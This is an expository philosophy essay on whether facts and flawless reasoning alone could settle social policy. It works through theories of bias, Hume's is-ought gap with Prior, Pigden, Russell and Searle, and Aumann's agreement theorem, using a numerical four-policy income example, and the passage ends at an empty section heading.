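# Whether an unbiased reasoner could find the correct social policy without moral premises

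## The question, its terms and an example in numbers

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether knowledge and sound reasoning can settle what a society should do. Suppose someone knew every relevant fact about a tax, a prison system or a health service, made no errors of logic and favoured no one. Could that person say which policy is correct without first assuming anything about what is good, fair or owed? If so, political disagreement results from ignorance and prejudice, and better research would eventually end it. Otherwise, two people could agree on all the evidence, reason flawlessly and still want different laws.

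The question also comes up in ordinary argument. In 2014–15 a poster on Less Wrong, an internet forum about clear thinking, wanted to improve the world through social science by running experiments, trying each policy on a small scale first, and acting on the results. Another reader replied that this left out values, and gave the example of a society that can cut economic inequality by some percentage if it accepts growth that is slower by some other percentage. No scientific finding can determine whether that trade-off is acceptable.

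The first poster reasonably replied that, in the poster's experience, people usually argue about whether such a trade-off exists and hardly ever about whether it is worth making. One side expects a policy to slow growth, while the other thinks inequality slows it. The poster also gave the example of prisons. Some people want them harsh, to deter crime, and others want them full of education, to reform the inmates. Both camps want less crime, and researchers could compare how often former inmates of harsh, gentle and ordinary prisons reoffend. The poster granted that whether a trade-off is worth it is a question of values, and proposed to do the science first and consult values only where good aims turn out to conflict.

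That covers much of real politics, but the prison example works only because the poster has already chosen the aim. Someone who believes that criminals deserve to suffer has a reason to prefer the harsh prison whatever the reoffending rates are. The poster also treated the question of which intervention produces the most improvement per unit of money as scientific, which it is once somebody has decided what counts as an improvement.

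Two kinds of claim are in play here. Descriptive claims say how things are: "harsh prisons reduce reoffending" is descriptive, even if it is false. Normative claims say how things ought to be or what is better, as in "criminals deserve to suffer" or "slower growth is a fair price for less inequality". A moral premise is an assumption about what is good, fair, permitted or owed, as opposed to an assumption about what is the case. (The thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion goes by the name of Hume's law.)

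In the same forum thread, the poster confessed to a private picture of the good society. Because specialisation raises output, the poster reasoned, a central state would employ experts to choose every citizen's career and daily schedule, with death as the penalty for disobedience. Nobody would own anything. The poster thought this would be a happy place to live. Other readers were appalled. One asked why the poster called the inhabitants citizens when they were slaves. Another pointed out that the picture assumed planners who were wholly benevolent, never made a mistake and held only values that all mankind shares. This reader predicted that if the poster stated those assumptions, people would object less to the ideal than to how unlikely it was.

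That prediction is probably right about some of the objectors and wrong about others. Infallible planners would never assign anyone the wrong career, but they still wouldn't give people a say, and the complaint about slavery was that people had no say.

After seeing the reaction, the poster decided to distrust the picture and to treat the taste for order as a bias to be corrected towards satisfying people's preferences, raising happiness and reducing suffering. Another reader suggested checking instead how far an intuition lies from that of the average human across history. By that measure, a liking for strong authority may not be unusual. Whether the taste counts as a bias could therefore depend on the standard used.

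### What "unbiased" means

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, has built a general theory on this dependence. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), he argues that bias, when the word is used as a criticism, is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A reviewer in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the idea with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that occasionally gets a case wrong because of faulty evidence is not biased, but a judge who thinks that defendants of one race are probably guilty is, because the judge will repeatedly err in the same direction.

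Which norm applies can depend on a person's role. In one of Kelly's examples, a woman named Frieda is sure before the trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who is sure because she saw him do it. The reviewer adds a case in which a mother at a swimming pool can save only one of two drowning children. She lets her own daughter drown and saves a stranger's son because he has better prospects. Most people would find this callous, but they would find it only tragic if a lifeguard with a duty to all the swimmers made the same choice.

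Kelly's account also explains how accusations of bias tend to arise, a pattern Johnson (2024) describes in *Varieties of Bias*, a survey of philosophical theories of bias. People check their own thinking against their own norms, find that it conforms, and conclude that they are unbiased. They then judge their opponents by the same norms and find many departures. Psychologists call the result the bias blind spot. Two people with opposed political views may be equally informed and equally rational and have the same evidence, yet on Kelly's view each will still be bound to think the other biased. More evidence will not help them if they disagree about the norm.

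Some cases fit the account awkwardly. As Johnson notes, someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard, but nobody would call that a bias. Kelly offers his account as an explication, a tidied version of the everyday concept for use in theory, and does not claim that it fits every use of the word "bias".

How to treat biases that nobody objects to is more contested. A bent coin that lands heads too often is biased but not at fault. Kelly therefore allows a second, non-pejorative sense of the word, which he uses to deal with counterexamples and to answer the sceptic who doubts that there is an external world. He concedes that people are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses but maintains that they know them to be false anyway. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction solves neither problem and that there is reason to be suspicious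 of the idea of a non-pejorative sense. Antony (2022), by contrast, takes the root meaning to be a bent or tendency, with nothing normative in it, and counts the coin as a good example. Kelly, replying to his critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), denies that every neutral use of the word is a misuse.

Antony's position relies on a rival theory of bias, which Johnson shares. Evidence nearly always fits more than one conclusion, and on this theory a bias is whatever inclines a mind towards one of them. The human visual system, for instance, treats light as coming from above, which is why people see a shaded circle on a flat page as a bump or a hollow. A reasoner with no biases in this sense could draw no conclusions from limited evidence, and would therefore be useless. People who ask for an unbiased judge want one without the bad biases. Johnson accepts that this neutral theory needs a further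 account of which biases are bad. Kelly thinks that many standard cases of bias do not involve ambiguous evidence.

We can take up the question about policy without settling this dispute, because on either view calling a reasoner unbiased says nothing definite until we name a standard. If Berker is right, "biased" is always a criticism, and a criticism needs a standard. If Antony and Johnson are right, the word alone criticises nothing, so "unbiased" can be a recommendation only once a standard is supplied from elsewhere. Stafford points out in *Good bias* that laboratory psychologists, too, must assume a standard that human judgement fails to meet before they can identify a bias, and the early studies often took theirs from logic or probability theory. For example, a gambler who has seen four heads in a row and thinks that tails is now due is biased by the standard of probability, which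 still puts the chance of tails at 50 percent.

For policy, the important distinction is between norms of belief and norms of fair treatment. Norms of belief require a person to follow the evidence, reason validly and give probabilities their proper weight. Norms of fair treatment concern what people may do to one another. A single decision can meet one set of norms and violate the other. The psychologist Joseph Cesario criticised experiments on stereotyping because participants who act on a stereotype may be making no error by Bayesian standards, the rules for adjusting probabilities to evidence. Seppälä (2022) replied that researchers may still have an ethical reason to call such decisions biased, because they reflect discrimination that is illegal and morally wrong. Cesario and Seppälä can disagree about this without either being mistaken about the data. Conversely, a basketball referee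 who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, and does so equally for both teams, gets the facts wrong but favours neither team.

Johnson describes a case that is harder to classify, in which an admissions tutor judges applicants only on standardised test scores and takes care not to learn their sex. Mary scores badly and the tutor rejects her. Suppose that women score lower on these tests because they have had less access to preparation. The tutor has not favoured anyone in the ordinary sense, yet Johnson thinks one could argue that the method is biased against women. Whether it is depends on what the tutor owes to applicants whom others have already disadvantaged, which cannot be determined from the scores.

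An unbiased reasoner is an imagined evaluator that knows the relevant facts, reasons without error and gives no one special favour. The first two requirements are norms of belief, and the third is a thin norm of treatment. The swimming pool example shows that this third norm still has some moral content, because it suits the lifeguard and not the parent. Requiring it of someone who judges policies for a whole country therefore assumes that the judge is in the lifeguard's position. Few people would dispute that assumption, and granting it slightly helps the case for a value-free verdict.

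An obvious objection is that no such reasoner exists, because everybody's thinking carries some ideology. *If You Can Be Bad, You Can Also Be Good*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that some people are plainly less objective than others. Its examples are the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, who calls school shootings fake, and an industry lobby whose own studies clear fossil fuels of blame for climate change. If people can be worse at being objective, they can also be better at it, and they can improve without ever reaching perfection. This is a convincing defence of trying to be objective. But both examples concern matters of fact, where nearly everyone accepts evidence as the measure of who is doing better. Two people who disagree about how much to give up for equality may share no standard for judging which of them is doing worse.

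The question does not depend on whether an unbiased reasoner exists. Imagining one is a way to remove ignorance, confusion and favouritism and see what disagreement is left.

### Three ways to do without moral premises

"Without moral premises" is itself ambiguous, and an argument that succeeds on one reading may be worthless on another.

In its strictest sense, the phrase means that the verdict follows logically from the facts alone. The reasoner starts with only descriptive premises and validly infers which policy to adopt. The forum poster's plan for prisons seems at first to work this way, but it has an unstated premise that crime should be reduced.

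A more ambitious idea is that the argument does contain moral premises, but nobody has to assume them because reason discovers them. A good enough mind would work out that suffering is bad, say, or that people are owed equal respect, roughly as mathematicians work out theorems. Any other mind that reasoned as well would reach the same principles.

The phrase can also mean that the verdict is the same whatever moral premises one uses. For example, one person may care only about the sum of happiness, another may put the worst-off first, and a third may care most about property rights. If their premises all lead them to prefer the same policy, an evaluator can recommend it to all three without deciding which of them is right. Each person still needs a moral premise to reach that verdict.

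These readings need separate tests. Reason might discover moral truths even if no policy follows logically from facts alone. And if reason discovers no moral truths, people with rival moralities might still agree about a particular law.

### Four policies

The tests can be applied to a small example, a country with three groups of equal size. Everyone within a group has the same income. The government can leave things as they are (policy A) or adopt policy B, C or D. The table shows each person's yearly income in thousands of pounds. The total is the sum of one person's income from each group, so the country's income is that total times the number of people in a group.

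| Policy | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no change) | 10 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 18 | 40 | 86 | 144 |
| C | 12 | 42 | 101 | 155 |
| D | 16 | 44 | 90 | 150 |

The unbiased reasoner knows all of these effects for certain, which is far more than any real government knows. The example assumes this so that disagreement about the four policies cannot be due to uncertain forecasts.

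Policy B closely resembles the trade-off from the forum, except that income drops once instead of growing more slowly. Compared with policy A, each person in the poorest group has 8 more, each person in the richest group has 14 less, and the middle group is unchanged. The country's total income is 4 percent lower. The richest have a little under five times as much as the poorest, compared with ten times under A.

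Everyone has more under C than under A, with 2 more for each person in the poorest and middle groups and 1 more for each person in the richest. C has the highest total of the four, and the richest still have more than eight times the income of the poorest. D has the same total as A, but each of the richest has 10 less, each of the poorest has 6 more, and each person in the middle has 4 more.

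## Whether facts alone can entail a verdict on policy

On the strictest reading of "without moral premises", the unbiased reasoner has to deduce the right policy from the facts alone. David Hume doubted that anyone could do this. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he complained that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, saying only what is or is not so, and then, without warning, start saying what ought or ought not to be so. Hume thought this small change mattered a great deal because an "ought" expresses a new relation, and he could not see how anyone could deduce it from sentences that did not contain it.

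The objection to deriving policy from facts alone rests on an old idea about logic, that people cannot get out of a valid argument what they did not put in. Charles Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, illustrates it with the argument "God commands me to do this, so I ought to do it". This argument is invalid unless the speaker adds the moral premise that one ought to do whatever God commands. The idea holds strictly in the traditional logic of syllogisms, which Hume probably had in mind, because the conclusion of a valid syllogism never contains a term that is missing from the premises. Modern logic recognises many more forms of argument, and some of them allow new terms in the conclusion.

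### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior, who had once defended Hume's law, used arguments of this kind against it in 1960. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an either-or sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true. If the either-or sentence is a moral claim, Prior has deduced a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it is not, he can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England, and deduce that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral claim. Either way, Hume's law in its simple form is false.

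The example is silly, but sentences of the same form are common in politics. Suppose a minister says that the only objection to policy D is that it would reduce national income. That amounts to saying that either D reduces national income or there is nothing wrong with it. An economist then correctly reports that D leaves national income unchanged. The minister's remark may have sounded like a summary of the debate, and the economist's report is purely factual, but anyone who accepts both is committed to accepting that there is nothing wrong with D.

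Brown (2015), in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, illustrates the same point with an insult. Neither "You are either a genius or an idiot" nor "You are no genius" is offensive on its own, but a person who says both has called you an idiot. Brown concludes that Hume's law is false if it requires at least one premise to be moral on its own, but true if it requires only that the premises taken together have moral content.

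### Replacing the "ought"

Pigden's repair begins with the suspicion that Prior's conclusion about New Zealanders has nothing to do with duty. The fact about tea also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, but this shows nothing about hedgehogs. Pigden calls a term in the conclusion of a valid argument vacuous if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other term of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. He then proves that any term that appears in the conclusion but not in the premises is vacuous.

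The proof relies on the fact that a logically valid argument stays valid whatever its non-logical words mean. Suppose that "ought" appears only in the conclusion, and that replacing it with some other term produces an invalid argument. Then there is a case in which the premises are true and the new conclusion is false. If "ought" meant the same as that other term, the original conclusion would also be false in that case, while the premises would still be true because they do not contain "ought". The original argument is therefore invalid too.

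Another of Prior's examples bears more closely on policy. Given that undertakers are church officers, it follows that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. In the same way, the income table entails that if the country ought to adopt the policy with the highest total income, it ought to adopt C, and that if it ought to adopt the policy under which the poorest have most, it ought to adopt B. Economic advisers supply governments with many useful conclusions like these. But the "ought" in them is vacuous, because the table equally entails that if the country ought never to adopt the policy with the highest total, it ought never to adopt C. A reasoner could deduce thousands of these conditionals and still have no verdict, because the table does not settle which of the "if" clauses is true.

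Pigden's proof works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog", whose meaning logicians may vary when they test an argument. Many logicians instead treat it as a logical word with fixed rules, like "not" or "all", and call the study of those rules deontic logic. One common rule is that whatever ought to be the case is permissible. If that is a truth of logic, it follows from any premises, including purely factual ones, and logicians cannot replace its "ought" with "hedgehog". Pigden answers that deontic logic is not really logic. Its standard version makes it obligatory that it either rain or not rain. It also rules out tragic situations in which a person both ought and ought not to do something, though some moral systems accept that these occur.

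Gerhard Schurz, by contrast, accepts deontic logic and has proved a version of Hume's law that holds within it. Pigden explains the theorem in a review of Schurz's *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997). If a conclusion containing an "ought" follows validly from purely descriptive premises, one can replace whatever stands inside the "ought" with anything else, including its opposite, and the argument stays valid. So if the income table entailed a longer sentence containing "the country ought to adopt D", it would also entail the same sentence with "the country ought not to adopt D" instead. The theorem does not cover systems of logic that include bridge principles, which are rules linking "ought" directly to descriptive terms.

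### Russell's proof

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell proves a version of the law that allows for bridge principles and does not need a list of moral words. Her proof uses models, which are imaginary set-ups that make every sentence of a language true or false. Each model contains possible worlds, or ways things could be. One is the actual world, and at least one counts as ideal. Something ought to be the case if it is the case in every ideal world, and it is permissible if it is the case in at least one. Premises entail a conclusion when no model makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

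We can change which worlds count as ideal in a model while leaving everything that happens in each world as it was. This doesn't affect "Tea-drinking is common in England", because its truth depends on what people in the actual world drink, but it can make "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" go from true to false. Russell defines a sentence as normative if such a change can make it false in at least one model where it was true, and as descriptive if no such change can.

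The proof starts with descriptive premises and a normative conclusion. Suppose the premises are true in some model, and some shift in which worlds count as ideal makes the conclusion false there. The premises remain true, since no such shift can falsify descriptive premises. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion. This reasoning fails only if the conclusion is true wherever the premises are, whichever worlds count as ideal. Russell includes that exception in her version of the law as an "unless" clause.

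Both halves of Prior's dilemma now have an answer. If tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal, so the argument falls under the "unless" clause. In the argument concluding that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, the premises taken together are normative, because a shift can make them false. An earlier proof by Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, had a stricter definition of "normative" and no "unless" clause. Vranas (2010) objected that this definition left out plainly moral sentences such as "Every citizen ought to vote".

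We can apply Russell's proof to the four policies using a model with four possible worlds, one for each policy, and the incomes in the table. In the actual world, the country is under policy A.

| Worlds that count as ideal | The income figures | "The country ought to adopt D" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the world with D | True | True |
| Only the world with C | True | False |
| The worlds with C and D | True | False (D is merely permissible) |

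The figures are true in every row but the verdict is false in at least one, so the figures do not entail the verdict. The "unless" clause does not change this, because all four policies are possible. Adding more facts of the same kind, such as how happy each person would be under each policy or that most citizens consider D the fairest, would not create an entailment either. The second fact still only describes what citizens think, and their opinions stay the same whichever worlds are ideal.

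Someone who believes that the facts determine which worlds are ideal will object that Russell should not have varied the ideal worlds so freely. She could do so because she considered only logic, but the strongest arguments against Hume's law also appeal to things like the meanings of words.

### An argument with its missing premise

People who argue about policy seldom state all their premises. A supporter of D might say, "D gives the poorest more and costs the country nothing, so the government should adopt it." Written out in full, the argument would run like this:

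1. Under D, each person in the poorest group would have £16,000 a year instead of £10,000, and the country's total income would stay the same.
2. The government ought to adopt any policy that raises the incomes of the poorest without lowering the total.
3. Therefore, the government ought to adopt D.

The argument is now valid, and its second line is a moral premise. But that premise does not suit the supporter's purpose, because it also implies that the government ought to adopt Policy C, which raises the incomes of the poorest to £12,000 and increases the total. The government cannot adopt both policies. The supporter needs a narrower premise, for instance that the government ought to choose, among the policies that do not lower the total, the one that gives the poorest the most.

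That premise does pick out D, but people who agree on all the figures could still reject it for opposite reasons. Someone who would accept a 4 percent fall in total income to help the poorest further will prefer B. Someone else may think the government has no right to leave each of the richest £10,000 a year worse off.

### What the facts can rule out

George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that the widely accepted principle that "ought" implies "can" seems to break Hume's law. According to this principle, nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If so, the fact that a person cannot do something entails that they have no duty to do it. Russell accepts this argument as valid and treats it as a case covered by her "unless" clause, because something that happens in no possible world happens in no ideal world, whichever worlds count as ideal.

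The unbiased reasoner can therefore dismiss some proposals without any further moral premise. Suppose a campaigner demands a policy E that would give everyone £60,000 a year in an economy no larger than the present one. Three people, one from each group, would need £180,000 in total, but only £150,000 is available. E is impossible, so it is false that the government ought to adopt it. But A, B, C and D are all possible, so this reasoning cannot help anyone choose among them.

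If the facts also ruled out A, B and C, it would follow in Russell's logic that the country ought to adopt D, but D would then be the only possible outcome. Schurz proved a general result of this kind, as Pigden explains in his review of *The Is-Ought Problem*. Adding "ought implies can" to a standard deontic logic lets people infer a duty to act from the facts only if those facts also imply that somebody performs the action. Such a verdict could not help a government that is still deciding what to do.

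Advisers often call a policy impossible in a much weaker sense. When they call B politically impossible, they usually mean that voters or legislators would refuse to support it. These people could choose to support it, so their refusal does not show that they have no duty to do so.

Some people reject even the principle that "ought implies can". Pigden cites Martin Luther, who held that God foreknows everything by necessity. It seems to follow that nobody can act otherwise than they do, yet divine law still forbids some of their actions. Pigden does not defend this view, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that logic alone could refute it. If he is right, dismissing policy E requires a premise about duty, although almost everyone would accept that premise.

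### Promises and the rules of institutions

The most famous attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is" is John Searle's *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964). Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Jones speaks English, is serious, and is not acting in a play, so he has made a promise. Making a promise is, by definition, placing oneself under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation, other things being equal. Other things being equal, people ought to do what they are obligated to do, so Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars. Searle maintains that every premise is either an observable fact or true because of what the words mean.

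Russell's theorem does not refute Searle, because the theorem concerns logic alone and Searle also relies on the meanings of words. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, explains the difference with the argument "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife". Logic alone does not make this argument valid, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form and is invalid. The argument about Fritz is valid because of what "bachelor" means. Hume likewise defined a virtue as a quality that a spectator would approve of, which let him deduce moral conclusions from facts about human approval. So whether facts can entail a verdict on policy depends on whether any definition that links facts to duties is correct.

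Some of Searle's critics focused on the phrase "other things being equal". Judith and James Thomson argued that it conceals a moral judgement, because whoever applies it must judge that no weightier duty overrides the promise. Searle could instead move the phrase into the conclusion, which would then be that Jones ought to pay, other things being equal. Pigden agrees that this would still be a substantial moral claim, so he does not think the objection defeats Searle.

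He is more impressed by R. M. Hare's objection that a person can understand promising and still deny that promises create duties. The radical philosopher William Godwin did so in 1793. He argued that I ought to do what I promised if it is right, and ought not to if it is wrong, whether or not I promised it. His view is eccentric, but he clearly knew what a promise was.

Pigden compares promising to duelling. When the Duke of Wellington was prime minister, the Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused him of deceit, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. The challenge obliged Winchelsea to fight or apologise, but only according to the rules of duelling. Many people at the time understood the word "challenge" and still thought duelling barbaric. Similarly, Jones's words entail only that, according to the rules of promising, he ought to pay. To conclude that Jones morally ought to pay, Searle needs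 the further premise that people morally ought to follow those rules.

Searle tried to block the parallel by arguing that obligations require consent, which Jones had given and Winchelsea had not. Pigden replies that people in many societies have believed themselves bound to parents and rulers without agreeing to it, so consent cannot be part of what "obligation" means. This seems right, and it means that Searle's derivation still needs a moral premise.

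Suppose that the governing party promised policy D at the last election and then learned that C would leave every group better off than it is now. By the rules of promising, the party ought to adopt D. Whether it morally ought to do so depends on how much weight the promise should have against the £1,000 a year that each of the richest would gain under C and the £10,000 that each would lose under D. Similarly, a lawyer can work out from laws and constitutions what they require of a government, but not whether the government ought to obey them or try to change them.

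### If the facts fix what is right

Another argument starts from the idea that moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If two countries were alike in every non-moral respect, including their incomes, history and people, it would be very odd to say that a policy was right for one and wrong for the other. If the non-moral facts fix which policy is right, a reasoner who knows all of them would seem to need nothing else to identify it.

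Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, answers that the link between the facts and the verdict would not be a truth of logic. Supervenience implies that some statement of the form "if the facts are like this, the country ought to adopt that policy" is necessarily true, but the reasoner cannot deduce the verdict without knowing which one is true. Suppose one person wants the highest total income and another puts the poorest first. Both can accept supervenience, yet the first will say that C is right in both countries and the second will say that B is.

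Philosophers still disagree about how moral and non-moral facts are connected. If they are separate kinds of fact, a necessary link between them can look mysterious. Zangwill (2018) tries to remove this worry in *Brutalist Non-naturalism and Hume's Principle*. *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* argues that the focus on logic is a mistake and that the important question is whether non-moral facts alone can make a moral claim true. It concludes that they cannot. Even if they could, a reasoner would still have to find out which policy the facts make right.

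### Why moral claims could still be true

Pigden's review explains why Russell's theorem does not support the view that moral claims only express feelings and so are neither true nor false. Russell uses the same method to prove that statements about particular cases do not entail general statements, and that statements about the past do not entail statements about the future, with similar exceptions. For example, Burgess and Maclean, two of the Cambridge spies, fled to Russia, but it does not follow that all the Cambridge spies did, and in fact Blunt and Cairncross stayed behind. Nobody infers from these proofs that general statements or statements about the future cannot be true.

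Philosophers disagree about whether Hume's law reveals anything special about morality. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, argues that it is a fact about logic, just as nobody can deduce conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them. Schurz thinks the law holds because of particular features of moral concepts. Pigden once believed Schurz's theorem might support the view that moral claims do not state facts. He changed his mind because the theorem also applies to phrases such as "Smith believes that", and statements about what Smith believes are plainly true or false.

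Scientists accept general laws that they cannot deduce from their observations, so the lack of a deduction does not by itself make a claim unreasonable. A reasoner might therefore come to know that D is the right policy without deducing it from facts, perhaps by discovering moral principles through reason. Schurz argues that nobody can justify a moral claim by testing its consequences against observation, as scientists do with their theories, but Pigden found that part of Schurz's book less convincing than the logic.

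## Whether unbiased reasoners would agree on the facts

Hume's law would matter little in practice if nearly all political disagreement were about facts. The forum poster who wanted to test policies by experiment believed something close to this. Better reasoning would end most political arguments if it led everyone to agree on the facts, and if that agreement then led everyone to the same policy. Under some strong assumptions, ideal reasoners would provably come to agree on the facts, but there is no such guarantee that they would then want the same policy.

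Two people who knew every relevant fact could not disagree about any of them. Real evaluators have seen only part of the evidence, and different people have seen different parts, so it matters whether they would still agree if they reasoned without error.

### How evidence changes beliefs

An ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

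P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability the reasoner gave the hypothesis beforehand, and P(H | E) is the posterior. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that education in prison reduces reoffending. A trial has an 80 percent chance of showing a fall in reoffending if education works, and a 40 percent chance if it does not. The trial shows a fall. The overall probability of that result was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the official's posterior is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67 percent.

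An official who started at 10 percent would reach only 18 percent after the same trial, and would have reasoned just as well. Bayes' rule determines how much each official should change their estimate, but not what their starting estimate should be.

### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior if their posteriors are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, have common knowledge of them. The theorem holds even if they formed their posteriors from quite different information.

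Aumann illustrates it with a coin of unknown bias. Anna and Ben both start by considering every possible bias equally likely, so after seeing h heads in n tosses, each should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (h + 1) / (n + 2). Each tosses the coin once in private. Anna gets heads, so her estimate is 2/3. Ben gets tails, so his is 1/3. When they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw. Both then know that two tosses produced one head, and both move to 1/2.

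Agreeing is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made. Say Anna had three heads in four tosses and Ben had one head in four. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Ben cannot tell whether Anna's 2/3 comes from four tosses or one, so he may reasonably give his own evidence more weight. They revise their estimates, announce the new ones, learn from these and revise again. The theorem implies that this continues until the estimates are equal.

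The proof starts from what is common knowledge between Anna and Ben. Anna's private evidence could take several forms consistent with it, and her estimate must be the same in all of them, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of heads given the common knowledge alone is an average of these identical estimates, so it equals her estimate. The same reasoning applies to Ben. Because they have the same prior, this probability is the same for both of them, so their estimates are equal.

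Two unbiased reasoners can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows when adapted to policy. Suppose the economy is in one of four equally likely states, and a tax cut would raise growth only in states 1 and 4. Anna can tell from her data whether the economy is in one of the first two states or one of the last two. Ben can tell only whether it is in state 4. If the economy is in state 1, Anna thinks the tax cut has a 1/2 chance of working, and Ben, who has ruled out only state 4, thinks it has a 1/3 chance. If each knows what kind of data the other has, each can work out the other's estimate, but their estimates still differ.

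They can disagree because Ben cannot rule out state 3, in which Anna would not know his estimate. They resolve the disagreement by announcing their estimates to each other. Ben announces 1/3, from which Anna learns that the economy is not in state 4. If it were in state 3, she would now be certain that the tax cut would fail. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

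Taylor and Bosworth (2020), in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, describe a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that limits how long such exchanges need to take. Two such reasoners will, with high probability, come within ε of each other after around 1/ε² messages. That is roughly 100 messages to get within ten percentage points, and 10,000 to get within one. The number does not depend on how much either of them knows, but the result assumes that they learn nothing from anyone else in the meantime.

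The economist Robin Hanson dropped that assumption and proved that ideal reasoners may disagree at any given moment, but that neither can predict the direction in which the other will differ. If Anna expects Ben's next estimate to be lower than hers, she has a reason to lower her own. In politics, by contrast, a socialist can predict fairly well which side a libertarian will take on next year's minimum wage, and does not change position as a result. Hanson and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen, in a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib (2015), describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". People who ignore that summary must doubt the other person's honesty or reasoning, start from a different prior, or favour their own judgement because it is theirs.

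### Where priors come from

The assumption that people share a prior is the most contested part of Aumann's theorem. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann remarked that his result might be evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may also suspect each other of systematic errors, like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had recently described.

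Hanson's argument for common priors concerns where priors come from. Suppose that genes and upbringing made Anna more optimistic than Ben about markets. She could keep her prior if she had reason to think that the process that gave it to her tracks the truth better than the one that gave Ben his. Without such a reason, as Taylor and Bosworth put it, preferring her own prior is a kind of partiality. (They go on to argue that a similar impartiality about values would bring people to agree on policy too.)

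This is a reasonable demand of someone who is supposed to favour nobody, but it goes beyond consistency. Anna could keep her optimistic prior and obey Bayes' rule for the rest of her life without contradicting herself. Even if she and Ben accept that they ought to share a prior, the rule does not determine which one.

The dispute over priors matters less when evidence is plentiful. If Anna starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and Ben starts out fairly sure the coin is fair, as if he had seen nine heads and nine tails, they will disagree after only a few tosses. After four tosses, three of them heads, Anna puts the chance of another head at 67 percent and Ben puts it at 54 percent. After 400 tosses with 300 heads, her estimate is 75 percent and his is 74 percent. But a government can't repeat the same tax reform hundreds of times in the same country, so priors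 may continue to matter for a long time on such questions.

We can grant that unbiased reasoners share a common prior. Sharing a prior is a norm of belief, so granting it adds no moral premise. If the reasoners then talk for long enough, they will agree about every probability that bears on a policy.

### The same probabilities and opposite choices

Economists usually model a rational choice under uncertainty with expected utility. An evaluator lists the possible outcomes of a policy, multiplies the probability of each by its utility (a number for how good the evaluator takes it to be) and adds up the results:

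EU(policy) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The best policy has the highest total. Probabilities and utilities enter the formula separately, and Aumann's theorem concerns only the probabilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who formalised the theory in the 1940s, derived it from a few axioms of consistency. One requires that anybody who prefers B to C and C to D also prefers B to D. Another requires that anybody who prefers B to C also prefers a lottery ticket for B to an otherwise identical ticket for C. A person who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility on some scale. The axioms do not determine which scale, and somebody who consistently wanted the poor to be poorer would satisfy them all.

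The income table gave the results of all four policies as certain. To see the effect, suppose instead that policy B is a gamble. It has a 75 percent chance of working as planned, which would give the three groups incomes of 18, 40 and 86 thousand pounds, and a 25 percent chance of driving investment abroad, which would leave them with 10, 36 and 80. Policy C is still certain to give them 12, 42 and 101. Two evaluators accept all these figures, but one takes utility to be total income and the other takes it to be the income of the poorest group.

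| Policy | Expected total income | Expected income of the poorest |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.75 × 144 + 0.25 × 126 = 139.5 | 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 10 = 16 |
| C | 155 | 12 |

The evaluator who judges by total income chooses C, and the one who judges by how the poorest fare chooses B. Neither has made a mistake about evidence or logic, and neither would learn anything from the other, however many messages they exchanged.

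The choice between B and C also depends on the facts, because B gives the poorest a higher expected income only if its chance of working is above 25 percent. An evaluator who cares only about the poorest but puts that chance at 20 percent would expect them to have 11.6 under B, and would choose C. So when one person supports B and another supports C, we cannot tell from their choices alone whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters.

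### How far experts diverge on the same data

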